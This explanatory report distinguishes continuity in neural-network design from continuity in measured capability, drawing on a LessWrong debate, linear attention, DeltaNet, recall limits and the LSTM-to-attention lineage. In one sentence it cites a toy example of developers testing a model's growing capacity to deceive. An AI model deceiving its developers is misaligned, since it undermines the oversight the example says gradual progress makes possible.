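# Small changes to neural architectures and smooth progress in AI: how to judge whether tinkering can produce a new kind of architecture

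## Two kinds of smooth progress, and how they came to be told apart

Progress in artificial intelligence can be smooth in two senses. Developers may build each new system as a small variation on the one before, or the measured abilities of the best systems may rise at a steady pace. People tend to call both "gradual" or "continuous", and the two often occur together, but forecasters go wrong when they treat evidence for one as evidence for the other.

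The difference matters most in arguments about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to predict text and can then write, answer questions and operate software. Some people expect companies to keep adjusting these models until they reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. Others expect that LLMs will fall short, that AGI needs a new architecture, and that progress will therefore stall and later jump. Both groups link a claim about design to a claim about pace, usually without arguing for the link.

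Both views are current. In October 2026, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) carried an older remark by Chollet, whose organisation runs reasoning tests for AI: "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". He blamed the industry's overindulgence in LLMs. In the Chinese technology press, *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (机器之心, 2026) reports that two people who had led work on large models at OpenAI and Google left to compete over the next generation of architecture. One of them, Jerry Tworek, had long believed that large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was the last missing piece, but now holds that it has not led to AGI.

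*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts for the sake of argument the sceptics' premise that AGI needs a new paradigm, but rejects their conclusion. It argues that the new paradigm would most likely start from wherever LLMs stop improving and advance at the present rate. So two people can agree that the design must change and still disagree about how fast capability will rise.

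### Architecture, weights and training

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. To apply it to text, software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a list of numbers. The architecture is the fixed plan of which operations the network performs on those numbers and how the operations connect. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the operations, and a large model has billions of them. The training method is the procedure that sets the weights, nearly always a form of gradient descent. A computer works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the network's error, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

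Developers can improve a model through any of these, or through better data and faster chips, but only a change to the plan is a change of architecture. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists landmarks in the development of modern LLMs, including the transformer (2017), the use of human feedback to make chatbots (2022), and models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer (2024). The last two changed how developers trained and ran the networks but didn't require a new plan.

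The simplest architecture is the fully connected network, which consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple curve. A layer therefore computes h = φ(Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W contains the weights, b contains the constants and φ is the curve. Such a network suits inputs of fixed size. It suits text badly because sentences vary in length and because each input position has its own weights, so what the network learns about a word in third place does not carry over to the same word in seventh place.

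The LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading language-model design before 2017, takes the tokens in order, applies the same weights at every step, and carries along a memory c of fixed size. At step t it updates the memory by the rule

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ

Here gₜ is new content that the network computes from the current token and its own previous output, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The "gates" fₜ and iₜ are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. fₜ sets how much old memory to keep, and iₜ sets how much new content to add. Where fₜ stays close to 1, information survives over many steps. The design has two drawbacks. A long document must fit into the same small memory as a short one, and step 500 cannot begin until step 499 has finished, which wastes hardware that works best when doing many calculations at once.

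Attention removes the need to squeeze everything through that memory. For each position in the text, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update one position, it compares that position's query with the key of every position it may draw on, then converts the comparisons into shares that add up to 1. The share aⱼ of position j is proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the length of the lists. The result is the average of the values weighted by these shares, Σ aⱼvⱼ. In the sentence "The keys that Anna left outside were wet", the position of "were" can give a large share to "keys", five words back, and get the plural directly from it. Researchers first added attention to recurrent translation networks, about three years before the transformer.

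The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, dropped the step-by-step memory and let positions exchange information through attention alone. Its layers alternate between attention and a small fully connected network that works on each position separately, so the oldest of these designs is a component of the newest. During training, a computer can process all positions of a text in parallel, but the number of comparisons between positions grows with the square of the text's length.

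### Loss, compute and scaling laws

Developers measure a language model's error by its loss. At each position in a test text, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

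Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training. When researchers train models of the same general design at growing sizes, the loss falls along a regular curve, which they call a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

C is compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and α is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the rest shrinks. If α is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the removable part of the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving that part takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times as much. A new architecture can lower A, so that it gets the same result with a fixed fraction of the compute, or raise α, so that its advantage widens as compute grows.

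People often cite scaling laws in arguments about gradual progress. A scaling curve shows how performance changes with size when the design stays roughly constant. Its smoothness is evidence about how performance responds to compute, not about whether one architecture can turn into another by small steps. A steady fall in loss also need not mean a steady rise in what people can use a model for.

The total fall in cost over the years also has several causes. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm itself amount to the transformer plus "maybe 10×" since 2018. It also cites nanochat, a small project that matches the performance of OpenAI's GPT-2 at 1/600 of the training cost. If both numbers are right, a factor of about 60 came from elsewhere, such as cheaper hardware and better data. The author wrote the post quickly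 and disclaims expertise, so the split is a rough guess, but it shows how a large and steady gain could coexist with rather modest changes in the algorithm.

### The exchange of March 2025

The distinction between the two kinds of smoothness came out of an argument on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI risk. *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, March 5, 2025) set out a pessimistic view of LLMs. Ruthenis wrote that no known way of improving them would lead to AGI, and that at some unknown point someone would find a different approach. It might be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture", or something wholly new that combined neural networks with symbolic reasoning. He accepted scaling laws but objected that "they measure perplexity, not general intelligence". A moderator curated the post, and it drew a long discussion in which many readers disputed how limited LLMs were.

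One reader objected to the sentence about the slight tweak because they thought Ruthenis underestimated gradual improvement. Human intelligence arose through small evolutionary changes, and nobody can name the period in which it became general. It is also hard to name a single algorithmic improvement that made modern LLMs succeed. Developers might therefore keep making adjustments until they had AGI, and at some point one could call the result a new architecture even though every step had been gradual.

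This claim was about designs, and so was Ruthenis's reply. He argued that small changes add up to large ones under evolution or gradient descent, but that human invention does not work that way, and that the move from fully connected networks to transformers had not been continuous.

In the next answers, participants changed the subject, apparently without meaning to. One wrote that continuous progress does not require a continuous space of possible technologies, only many separate sources of small improvements. That is reasonable as a claim about progress in results, but it does not address whether those improvements could carry engineers from one kind of design to another. Thomas Kwa, whom another participant credits by name, discussed both design and performance in a single comment. He pointed to the inventions that came between fully connected networks and transformers, then observed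 that a graph of perplexity, a measure of performance, shows basically no jump when transformers arrive, only a possible slope change (a lasting change in the rate of progress).

The field's vocabulary made this mistake easy to make. In writing on AI safety, "continuity" usually refers to capability. *Continuity assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a toy example in which developers keep testing a large model for its ability to deceive. If capability is continuous, the model will not go from very bad at deception to deadly in one training step, and the developers will see systems of intermediate ability first. That gives them more than one attempt at alignment, the task of making a system pursue the goals its makers intend. This reasoning applies whether or not the architecture has changed recently.

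Ruthenis's reply shows how the two questions differ. The best technology for some purpose today often descends from a series of gradual improvements, but its ancestors need not have been the best technology of their own time. Cars descend from earlier machines, while the best personal transport before them was the horse, and no one developed the car out of the horse. In this report, a design's lineage is the chain of earlier designs from which people developed it, and the frontier is the best performance available from any system at a given date. A design can have an unbroken lineage even if most of its ancestors performed far below the frontier of their time.

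His opponent then split the dispute in two. He asked whether technologies that receive a lot of resources tend to improve by jumps or very large changes of slope, and whether technologies from one lineage often replace those from another. The two now agreed about lineage. The opponent kept arguing about pace because the post had predicted that the new approach would bring catastrophe within a year, which would require extraordinarily fast progress whatever the lineage.

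Ruthenis began to answer, then asked how the conversation had got there. He wrote that the original disagreement was about whether incremental changes could turn the LLM architecture into a qualitatively different one: "It's not about continuity-in-performance, it's about continuity-in-design-space." To him, the question of how abruptly capability would rise once someone found the right architecture was a completely different topic, which he did not want to pursue there.

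He was right about the subject of the first exchange. His opponent also had a fair point, since a reader of the post would care about the predicted pace at least as much as about where the design came from. The distinction is useful even if neither of them concedes.

### Four combinations

A sequence of architectures has continuity in design if each differs only slightly from the one before. Progress has continuity in performance if measured capability stays close to what its past trend predicts. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, provides a standard measure of discontinuity in performance. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above the extrapolated trend, and expresses its size as the number of years of progress at the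 past rate that would have produced the same improvement. The group uses judgment to decide how to extrapolate, so two careful people can disagree about how large a jump was, or whether there was one.

Since either kind of continuity can hold or fail, there are four cases.

| | Performance smooth | Performance jumps |
|---|---|---|
| **Design smooth** | Open language models since 2017: repeated revisions of the transformer, with steadily better results | Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 (2024): about sixteen times as much text per input, in one release of the same model family |
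| **Design broken** | Horses to cars: a separate lineage, and early cars only slightly better | Chemical explosives to the atomic bomb (1945): a different physical principle, with thousands of times the energy for the weight |

The atomic bomb is the clearest example. The Hiroshima bomb weighed a little over four tonnes and released the energy of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, and no improvement to TNT leads to a fission weapon. The car is a weaker example because it rests on a participant's estimate in the LessWrong thread that cars of around 1910 were only a little better than horses. The estimate is plausible for travel on the roads of the time, but no one in the thread offered measurements.

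Open language models fit their cell well in design, since developers have revised most details of the transformer but kept its basic plan. But architecture only partly explains their better results. *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* (2026) also credits good training problems and access to tools. A model that can search the web no longer has to guess at facts, and one that can run small Python programs avoids basic arithmetic mistakes.

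The Llama example comes from the same post. Meta's Llama 3 could take in 8,192 tokens at a time, and its successor, Llama 3.1, could take in 128,000. This was a large jump in input length for the Llama family, and Meta achieved it with the same basic architecture. But rival models already accepted inputs that long, so the frontier did not jump. Whether performance was smooth depends on which models one plots and on what scale.

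The table can also be used to sort forecasts. Someone who expects developers to adjust LLMs until they reach AGI at the present pace predicts smooth design and smooth performance. The slogan about a dead end, followed by a stall and a leap, combines a break in design with a jump in performance. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even a break in design would probably leave the pace unchanged. Ruthenis expected a jump whether the decisive change was a slight tweak or something entirely new. Evidence that capability rises steadily would therefore count heavily against his forecast of the pace, but evidence that architectures change gradually would not affect it.

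### A toy series

Neither kind of continuity implies the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an architecture consists of 20 parts, and two laboratories each release one model a year for five years. Each model takes the same test, scored from 0 to 100.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A: parts changed since last year | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Laboratory A: score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 80 |
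| Laboratory B: parts changed since last year | – | 1 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Laboratory B: score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |

Laboratory A never changes more than one part in twenty, so its designs are continuous, but its scores jump. After three years, the trend of 10 points a year implies a score of 40 for the fourth model, which scores 70. The extra 30 points equal three years of progress at the old rate. The score then rises by 10 points a year again, so this is a discontinuity without a change in slope.

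Laboratory B replaces nearly its whole design in the fourth year, but an observer who saw only the scores could not tell. The laboratory may have worked on the new design for years while it scored worse than the old one, then released it in the first year it scored slightly better. In the thread, Ruthenis offered much the same guess about why new technologies so often arrive without a jump.

If Laboratory B's last model had scored 60 instead of 50, it would be above the trend, but that one score could reflect either a single jump of 10 points or the start of a faster rate of progress. Forecasters need results from later models to tell which, and they usually won't have them soon after a change of architecture.

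Smooth progress in design and smooth progress in performance can occur separately because performance depends on more than design. Write the score as P = f(x, C), where x is the architecture and C the training compute, with data and training method held fixed. Small steps in x guarantee small steps in P only if compute also changes slowly and f is never steep, meaning that for some small number K, the scores of two designs at the same compute never differ by more than K times the distance between the designs. Neural networks do not reliably meet the second condition. Very deep networks, for instance, trained badly until researchers made the small change of adding skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Inferring smooth designs from smooth scores would require that designs far apart never score about the same, which is not true in general, since the horse and the early car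 performed about equally despite their very different designs.

Continuity in design also limits the size of each step but not the total change. Laboratory A could replace one part a year and, after 20 years, have an architecture that shares none of its 20 parts with the first, though no single year would look like a break. This is what the first reader meant in reply to Ruthenis. Gradual replacement works only if each intermediate model performs well enough for the laboratory to keep and build on.

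## Deciding what counts as a small change and what counts as a new architecture

In the invented series, the size of each laboratory's steps was clear because the parts were already counted. Real architectures have no agreed list of parts, and the same change can be small by one measure and entirely new by another. Until both sides say how they measure distance in the design space (the set of all architectures that engineers could build), they can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether progress was continuous.

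Different measures of the size of a change can give very different results. One change to the transformer replaces a single function in the attention formula, but it turns a memory that grows with the text into one of fixed size.

### One edited term

In a language model, the position t may draw only on itself and on earlier positions, a restriction that engineers call causal. With the factor 1/√d absorbed into the queries, the attention rule given earlier then produces this output at position t:

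oₜ = Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ), with both sums running over j = 1, …, t

The softmax is the step that exponentiates each q·k and divides by the total. The model needs the key and value of every earlier position to process the next token, because a later query may match any of those keys.

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, observed that any non-negative measure of similarity can take the place of exp(q·k). They used φ(q)·φ(k), where φ turns a list of numbers into a list of positive numbers. (Their φ adds 1 to each positive entry and replaces each negative entry x with eˣ.) The formula becomes

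oₜ = Σⱼ (φ(qₜ)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ / Σⱼ φ(qₜ)·φ(kⱼ)

The term φ(qₜ) now appears in every summand and does not depend on j, so it can move outside both sums:

oₜ = Sₜᵀφ(qₜ) / (zₜ·φ(qₜ)), where Sₜ = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ and zₜ = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)

Here φ(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ is a table that contains the product of each entry of φ(kⱼ) with each entry of vⱼ. Both S and z are running totals that start at zero, and each new token only adds to them:

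Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)vₜᵀ
zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)

The list z normalises the weights so that they add up to 1. Once the model has added a token to the totals, it can discard that token's key and value. The result, linear attention, is a recurrent network that, like the LSTM, carries a fixed-size memory from one token to the next.

The same trick does not work with the original function. The series exp(q·k) = 1 + q·k + (q·k)²/2 + … never ends, so φ would need infinitely many entries to reproduce it exactly. The edit therefore changes what the network computes. The memory saving also depends on the new order of calculation. An engineer who put in φ but still compared every query with every key would get the same outputs as the recurrent version but save no memory.

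An attention layer runs several computations, called heads, side by side. For one head with d = 128 and a text of 100,000 tokens, softmax attention stores a 128-number key and a 128-number value for each token, or 2 × 128 × 100,000 = 25.6 million numbers. If φ also has 128 entries, linear attention stores the 128 × 128 table S and the 128 entries of z, or 16,512 numbers, about 1,550 times fewer. At a million tokens, softmax attention stores 256 million numbers and linear attention still stores 16,512. Softmax attention stores fewer numbers only for texts of up to 64 tokens.

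### What the edit costs in recall

A fixed-size table can't hold unlimited text, and when keys overlap, their values mix. Suppose φ has two entries and each value is a single number. One pair has φ(k) = (1, 0) and value 3, and another has φ(k) = (0, 1) and value 7. Then S = (3, 7) and z = (1, 1), and a query with φ(q) = (1, 0) returns exactly 3. After the model adds a pair with φ(k) = (1, 1) and value 5, the same query returns 8/2 = 4, which is not one of the stored values. Because softmax attention keeps the pairs separate, a larger query can shift nearly all the weight to the best match. In linear attention, a larger φ(q) multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the output stays the same.

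In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) derived a limit from this. Values stay unmixed only if the keys are orthogonal (the dot product of any two is zero), and a 128-dimensional space can hold at most 128 orthogonal keys. A working model can exceed that number because it can tolerate some mixing as long as the right token is still more probable than the others. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained small models to memorise random pairs. The models recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers of memory with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and one for every 36 with a vocabulary of 32,768. If these ratios also apply to the head in the example, it could hold about 450 to 510 pairs.

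*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) proves a theoretical limit for a simplified version of Mamba, another design with a fixed memory. The memory it needs for reliable recall grows in proportion to the number of facts and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and no scheme can reduce this requirement by more than a constant factor. Better training can bring a design closer to the limit but cannot remove it.

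In ordinary text, fixed-memory models do worse than softmax attention mainly on a small share of the tokens. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained five models of about 340 million weights on the same 15 billion tokens, one with softmax attention and four fixed-memory models with later refinements of linear attention. On most tokens, the fixed-memory models' losses were within 0.04 of the softmax model's. On tokens that completed a rare two-token phrase from earlier in the same text, their losses were 0.12 to 0.22 higher. The gap was widest, at 0.52 to 0.85, where a rare token returned after the same preceding token and at a distance of at least 512 tokens. There the fixed-memory models gave the right token roughly half the probability that the softmax model gave it.

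The weakness is clearer in copying. Lindqvist and Orvieto presented a passage of 2,048 tokens twice in a row and measured how often each model correctly predicted the next token of the second copy. The softmax model was right 95.4% of the time. DeltaNet, a refinement of linear attention that corrects the value stored under a key instead of just adding to it, was right 56% of the time, and it could predict about half the tokens without the first copy. But after further training on copying, the same DeltaNet reached 99.8% on passages of 4,096 tokens, so much of the gap came from how the researchers had trained it. The further training also reduced its accuracy on text without an earlier copy from 49.4% to 22.4%. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested the plain linear attention derived above only on artificial tasks, so the figures for natural text apply to its descendants.

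Engineers often keep some softmax layers in linear-attention models. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) explains that these hybrids are meant to fix weak retrieval from long texts. Recall remains the transformer's strong point even when compared with hybrids. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) tested a transformer against a closely matched hybrid. The hybrid predicted most kinds of words better, but its advantage nearly vanished on repeated phrases, which a model can predict by recalling the earlier text.

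### Four measures of distance

We can judge how far linear attention is from the transformer by counting the edits, comparing what each design can express, comparing how memory and computation grow with input length, or checking whether the network keeps learning after training. The table applies these measures to four changes that engineers have made.

| Change | Edits | What the design can express | Memory as the text grows | Learning after training |
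|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention to linear attention | One function | Loses exact recall from very long texts | From growing to fixed | Arguably begins |
| Full attention to attention over the last 4,096 tokens | One limit | Loses direct access to older text | From growing to fixed | No change |
| Doubling one constant in DeltaNet | One number | Gains the ability to track any sequence of swaps | Stays fixed | No change |
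| Gated DeltaNet, with the doubled constant, in three of every four attention layers | Most layers | Gains tracking and keeps recall | Grows about a quarter as fast | Arguably begins in those layers |

Researchers in neural architecture search, the automated search for good network designs, draw a network as a graph of operations and connections. *Visual Analysis of Neural Architecture Spaces for Summarizing Design Principles* (2022) uses the graph edit distance, the minimum total weight of the edits that turn one graph into another. This distance depends on the choice of operations and weights. Replacing softmax attention with linear attention is one edit if the graph treats attention as a single operation, but several if it shows the exponential and the multiplications separately. *Shortest Edit Path Crossover* (2022) gives every type of edit a weight of 1. On that scale, adding fifty copies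 of an existing layer, which needs no new idea, is a much larger change than replacing softmax attention.

A better distance between networks can account for the kind and size of each operation. *Neural Architecture Search with Bayesian Optimisation and Optimal Transport* (2018) proposes one, and supports it by showing that networks a small distance apart tend to perform similarly. Such a distance helps in searching for a good network, but if researchers choose it because nearby networks perform similarly, they can't then use it to test whether small changes in design produce small changes in performance. Even with a plain count of edits, the effect of one edit varies between collections of designs. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) took random walks that changed one operation or connection at a time, and found that accuracy stayed much more similar from step to step in some collections than in others.

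One test is expressive power. A design can express another if suitable weights make it compute the same thing. Without a limit on size, this test counts too many designs as equivalent. Katharopoulos and colleagues note that even softmax attention fits the recurrent form in theory, given an infinite-dimensional φ, so the transformer would already count as a recurrent network. Theorists therefore compare designs under fixed resources. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that match transformers with classes of logic circuits, depending on resources such as attention and numerical precision.

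A standard test is the shell game, in which someone swaps five objects many times and asks where one of them ended up. Under a widely believed but unproven conjecture about circuits, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve it for arbitrarily long sequences, because the order of the swaps matters and the layers can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. Some recurrent designs can solve it, and a tiny change may determine whether a design can. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeltaNet. At each step, the network multiplies its memory by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 1, this turns the pair (3, 1) into (2, 2), which erases the original order. If the designer writes 2β instead of β, the same step swaps the numbers, turning (3, 1) into (1, 3).

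In their experiment, models read short programs that repeatedly swapped the values of five variables and then had to give the value of one. A recurrent network with the doubled constant stayed almost perfect at every length they tested. Without the doubling, accuracy after 128 updates was 22%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. So the theory can place two designs far apart when they differ only by a factor of 2, and it can also group very different designs together. According to *M²RNN* (2026), neither transformers nor simple linear recurrent models can do hard state tracking, although a transformer's memory grows and a linear recurrent model's is fixed. We also can't tell from a network's expressive power what it will learn. One DeltaNet was able to copy but didn't do so until it got extra training.

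**Growth with input length** shows why linear attention matters to engineers, but it leaves out constant factors and how a design works internally. Merrill and colleagues give memory figures for one layer of a 7-billion-weight model at about 32,000 tokens. Full attention takes 512 MiB (a MiB is about a million bytes). Sharing keys and values within groups of heads cuts this to 128 MiB, but the layer stays in the same class because its memory still grows in proportion to the text. Also limiting attention to the last 4,096 tokens cuts it to 16 MiB and stops the growth, which puts the layer in the same class as the LSTM, though it still uses softmax attention. A hybrid with recurrent layers in three places out of four counts as a transformer by this measure, because the memory for its remaining attention layers keeps growing. Measuring growth in computation has the same limitation, since one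 full attention layer makes the total grow with the square of the length for long enough texts.

**Learning after training.** Many people would call a network new in kind if it kept learning while in use. Schlag and colleagues show how hard this is to pin down. In 1991, Schmidhuber described networks in which a "slow" net, with weights fixed after training, continually rewrites the "fast" weights of another net. Apart from the normaliser, the rule for rewriting them is the update of S derived above. One can therefore call S a memory, in which case the network only remembers, or a set of weights, in which case it learns from every token. DeltaNet makes the second description more tempting. Leaving out the normaliser, its update is

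Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜφ(kₜ)(vₜ − v̄ₜ)ᵀ

where v̄ₜ is the value that the memory currently returns for the key. This is exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error between v̄ₜ and vₜ, with βₜ as the step size. The algebra also runs the other way. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) rewrites an ordinary trained layer as attention over its training examples. A more useful question is what survives when the text ends. In these models, S normally starts again from zero with the next text, so nothing carries over from one user to another, and someone who has lasting learning in mind should not count them.

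Which of the four to use depends on the claim being judged. If the claim is about what engineers can reach by their usual adjustments, the right measure is the number of edits, with the allowed operations listed in advance. If the claim is that LLMs have a limit that only a new design can lift, the right test is whether the change removes that limit, regardless of the number of edits. The same change can then be both of Ruthenis's possibilities, the slight tweak and the wholly new approach.

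### Cutting a jump into small steps

A count of edits has a further weakness, which is that anyone can make a jump look gradual afterwards by dividing it finely enough. The step from softmax to linear attention is already a single edit, but it can be divided too. Mix the two similarity functions:

(1 − λ) exp(q·k) + λ φ(q)·φ(k)

At λ = 0 this is softmax attention, and at λ = 1 it is linear attention. An engineer could move λ from 0 to 1 in a hundred steps of 0.01, and with the weights held fixed, each small enough step would change the output only slightly. But at λ = 0.99 the head must still store all 25.6 million numbers, because the exponential remains in the formula. The entire reduction in memory comes in the last step, however small the steps are.

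Conversely, a long series of small inventions looks like a leap if one plots only the designs that became famous. Calling the progress gradual or abrupt therefore means little unless the speaker decides what counts as one step before looking at the history.

People who say that small changes can lead to a new architecture may mean one of three things, each harder to establish than the last.

- **A chain of small edits exists.** This is nearly always true. One can delete the old network piece by piece and then add the new one. *Visual Analysis of Neural Architecture Spaces* even adds dummy architectures to its graph to guarantee that a path exists between any two designs. Such a path says nothing about whether the designs on it are any good.
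- **Every intermediate design works.** This is a viable path, a chain in which each design performs well enough to be worth keeping. Whether one exists depends on the standard. "Trains at all" is a low bar, and "beats the best current model" is a very high one.
- **A search without foresight would find the chain.** Such a search looks only at designs one edit away, moves to one that scores better and repeats. A viable path may exist that it never takes, because the path first runs level or slightly downhill, or because a neighbouring design scores better and leads nowhere. *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search (2020)* measures this by the share of starting designs from which a local search ends close to the best design of all.

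Hybrid models, which mix attention and recurrent layers, make it possible to test whether a series of small changes can turn a transformer into a recurrent network. Engineers can replace attention layers one at a time, and they can carry over what a trained transformer has learned, as *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) does. At least one model well along in this series works. *Olmo Hybrid*, which has recurrent layers in three places out of four, reached the same loss on web text as a closely comparable transformer after 35% fewer training tokens, though its scaling exponent was not measurably different. A purely recurrent model also works if the standard is average loss. It falls short if the standard includes exact recall from long texts, and in that case the small changes don't lead all the way to a working recurrent network.

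Whether a blind search would move from softmax attention to a fixed-memory model depends on how it scores candidates. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiment, the tokens that complete a rare phrase from earlier in the text made up 1.7% of the total, so a loss 0.12 to 0.22 higher on those tokens raises the average loss by only 0.002 to 0.004. One of their four fixed-memory models did slightly better than softmax attention on all the other tokens, enough to give it the lower average loss. A search guided by average loss would have chosen that model despite its worse recall, while a search scored on copying would have rejected it.

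The participants in the LessWrong argument conflated these claims. The reader who objected to Ruthenis had to show at least that a viable path existed, not just that any two designs are some number of edits apart. But refuting Ruthenis's claim about human invention doesn't require proving that a blind search would succeed, because engineers have foresight. They can tolerate a poor intermediate design for years if they have theoretical reasons to expect it to lead to a better one, or use algebra to skip it. Katharopoulos and colleagues, for example, arrived at linear attention by rearranging a formula.

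### When a design is qualitatively new

Counting edits doesn't quite capture what Ruthenis meant by "qualitatively different". The historian Thomas Kuhn used the word paradigm for the shared theories and methods that tell scientists which puzzles to work on and how. Engineers have something similar, a design paradigm, which is a space of blueprints together with a way of reasoning about what is built from them. Car and locomotive engineers rely on the same physics, but they work from different blueprints and need different knowledge to predict how a machine will behave or diagnose why it has broken down. Unlike rival scientific theories, design paradigms can exist side by side, and engineers can combine them.

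On this view, a design is qualitatively new when its builders can no longer answer their questions by reasoning in the old way. Linear attention partly qualifies, because it changes how engineers reason about one component. An engineer who works with softmax attention asks which earlier tokens a position draws on and how much storage the text will need. With linear attention, the engineer mainly asks how many associations fit into the table, which of them interfere, and what the network should erase. DeltaNet came from asking those questions. But most of the old knowledge still applies. The hybrids use the same kinds of data and nearly the same training recipe as transformers, and scaling laws of the same form fit both.

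The criterion also separates a new paradigm from a new architecture, which people often treat as the same thing. When AI research shifted its focus from systems that learned by playing games against themselves to models that learned from text, engineers had to reason differently about data, training and failure. They would have had to do so even if the network had stayed the same, because the training method and the source of experience had changed.

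Its weakness is that ways of reasoning vary between people and change over time, so a design can look new in kind to one group and familiar to another. For example, researchers who came to linear attention from the transformer saw it as an approximation to softmax attention that needs less computation. Schlag and colleagues recognised that, except for the normaliser, it matched a network one of them had published in 1991, and they drew on that earlier line of work to identify the limit on its capacity and to find a remedy.

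## Tracing the ancestry of the transformer

Both sides of the LessWrong argument cited the move from fully connected networks to transformers, which Ruthenis said "definitely wasn't continuous". One reader objected that fully connected networks were a strange starting point, since the transformer replaced the LSTM. The original papers settle most of this disagreement because they explain what changed and why.

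One way to reconstruct a lineage is to list the parts of the finished design and find the earlier network in which each part first proved useful. For each part, the researcher asks what problem the designers wanted to solve, whether the change helped immediately, and whether they were editing the leading design or working on something else. Resemblance does not prove descent, and citations and shared authors are better evidence. Schmidhuber's 1991 network closely matches linear attention, for example, but "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, does not cite it.

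### From the LSTM to attention

Recurrent networks are older than the LSTM, but the early ones rarely learned links between distant steps. In training, the error signal passes backwards through the sequence, and every step multiplies it by some factor. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) explained that the signal grows exponentially if these factors are larger than 1 and vanishes if they are smaller. The S-shaped activation function in conventional networks of the time has a slope of at most 0.25, so a connection with weight 2 multiplies the signal by at most 0.5 at each step, which leaves less than a millionth of it after 20 steps.

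Their remedy was a memory cell that passes its content to the next step with a weight of exactly 1, which keeps the factor at 1. On its own, such a cell would take in irrelevant inputs and disturb other units at the wrong moments, so they added one gate for input and one for output. (The gate fₜ in the update rule above was added later.) The LSTM learned links across more than 1,000 steps, though only on artificial tasks. It was an edit to the recurrent network, a design that had little practical use at the time. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber conceded that existing recurrent methods had no clear advantage over ordinary networks that process a short window of recent inputs.

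Seventeen years later, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used LSTMs to translate whole sentences. One LSTM, the encoder, turns the source sentence into a list of 8,000 numbers. A second, the decoder, turns that list into a translation, one word at a time. The usual measure of translation quality is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the word sequences in a translation match those in human translations. From English to French, five such networks working together scored 34.81. A phrase-based system, the established kind of translator, scored 33.30, and the best system of that year scored 37.0. Reversing the word order of each source sentence raised a single network's score from 26.17 to 30.59 without any change to the architecture. The reversal put the first words of the source sentence close to the first words of the translation.

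In the same month, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio published *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). They suspected that the fixed-length list was a bottleneck, so they kept a separate list of numbers for every source word. Before the decoder produces each word of the translation, a small network scores all these lists for relevance, and the decoder receives their weighted average. This was the first widely used form of attention. When they trained both designs on the same sentences of up to 50 words, the score rose from 17.82 with the old design to 26.75 with the new one, or 28.45 with longer training. Unlike the new design, the old one did much worse on long sentences. Attention may not explain the whole improvement, because the new encoder also processed each sentence in both directions and the old one in only one.

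Attention immediately improved the design it was added to, but that design still trailed the phrase-based system, which scored 33.30 on the same test. The new network beat that system only on sentences without rare words, by 36.15 to 35.63.

### Parts from other lines of work

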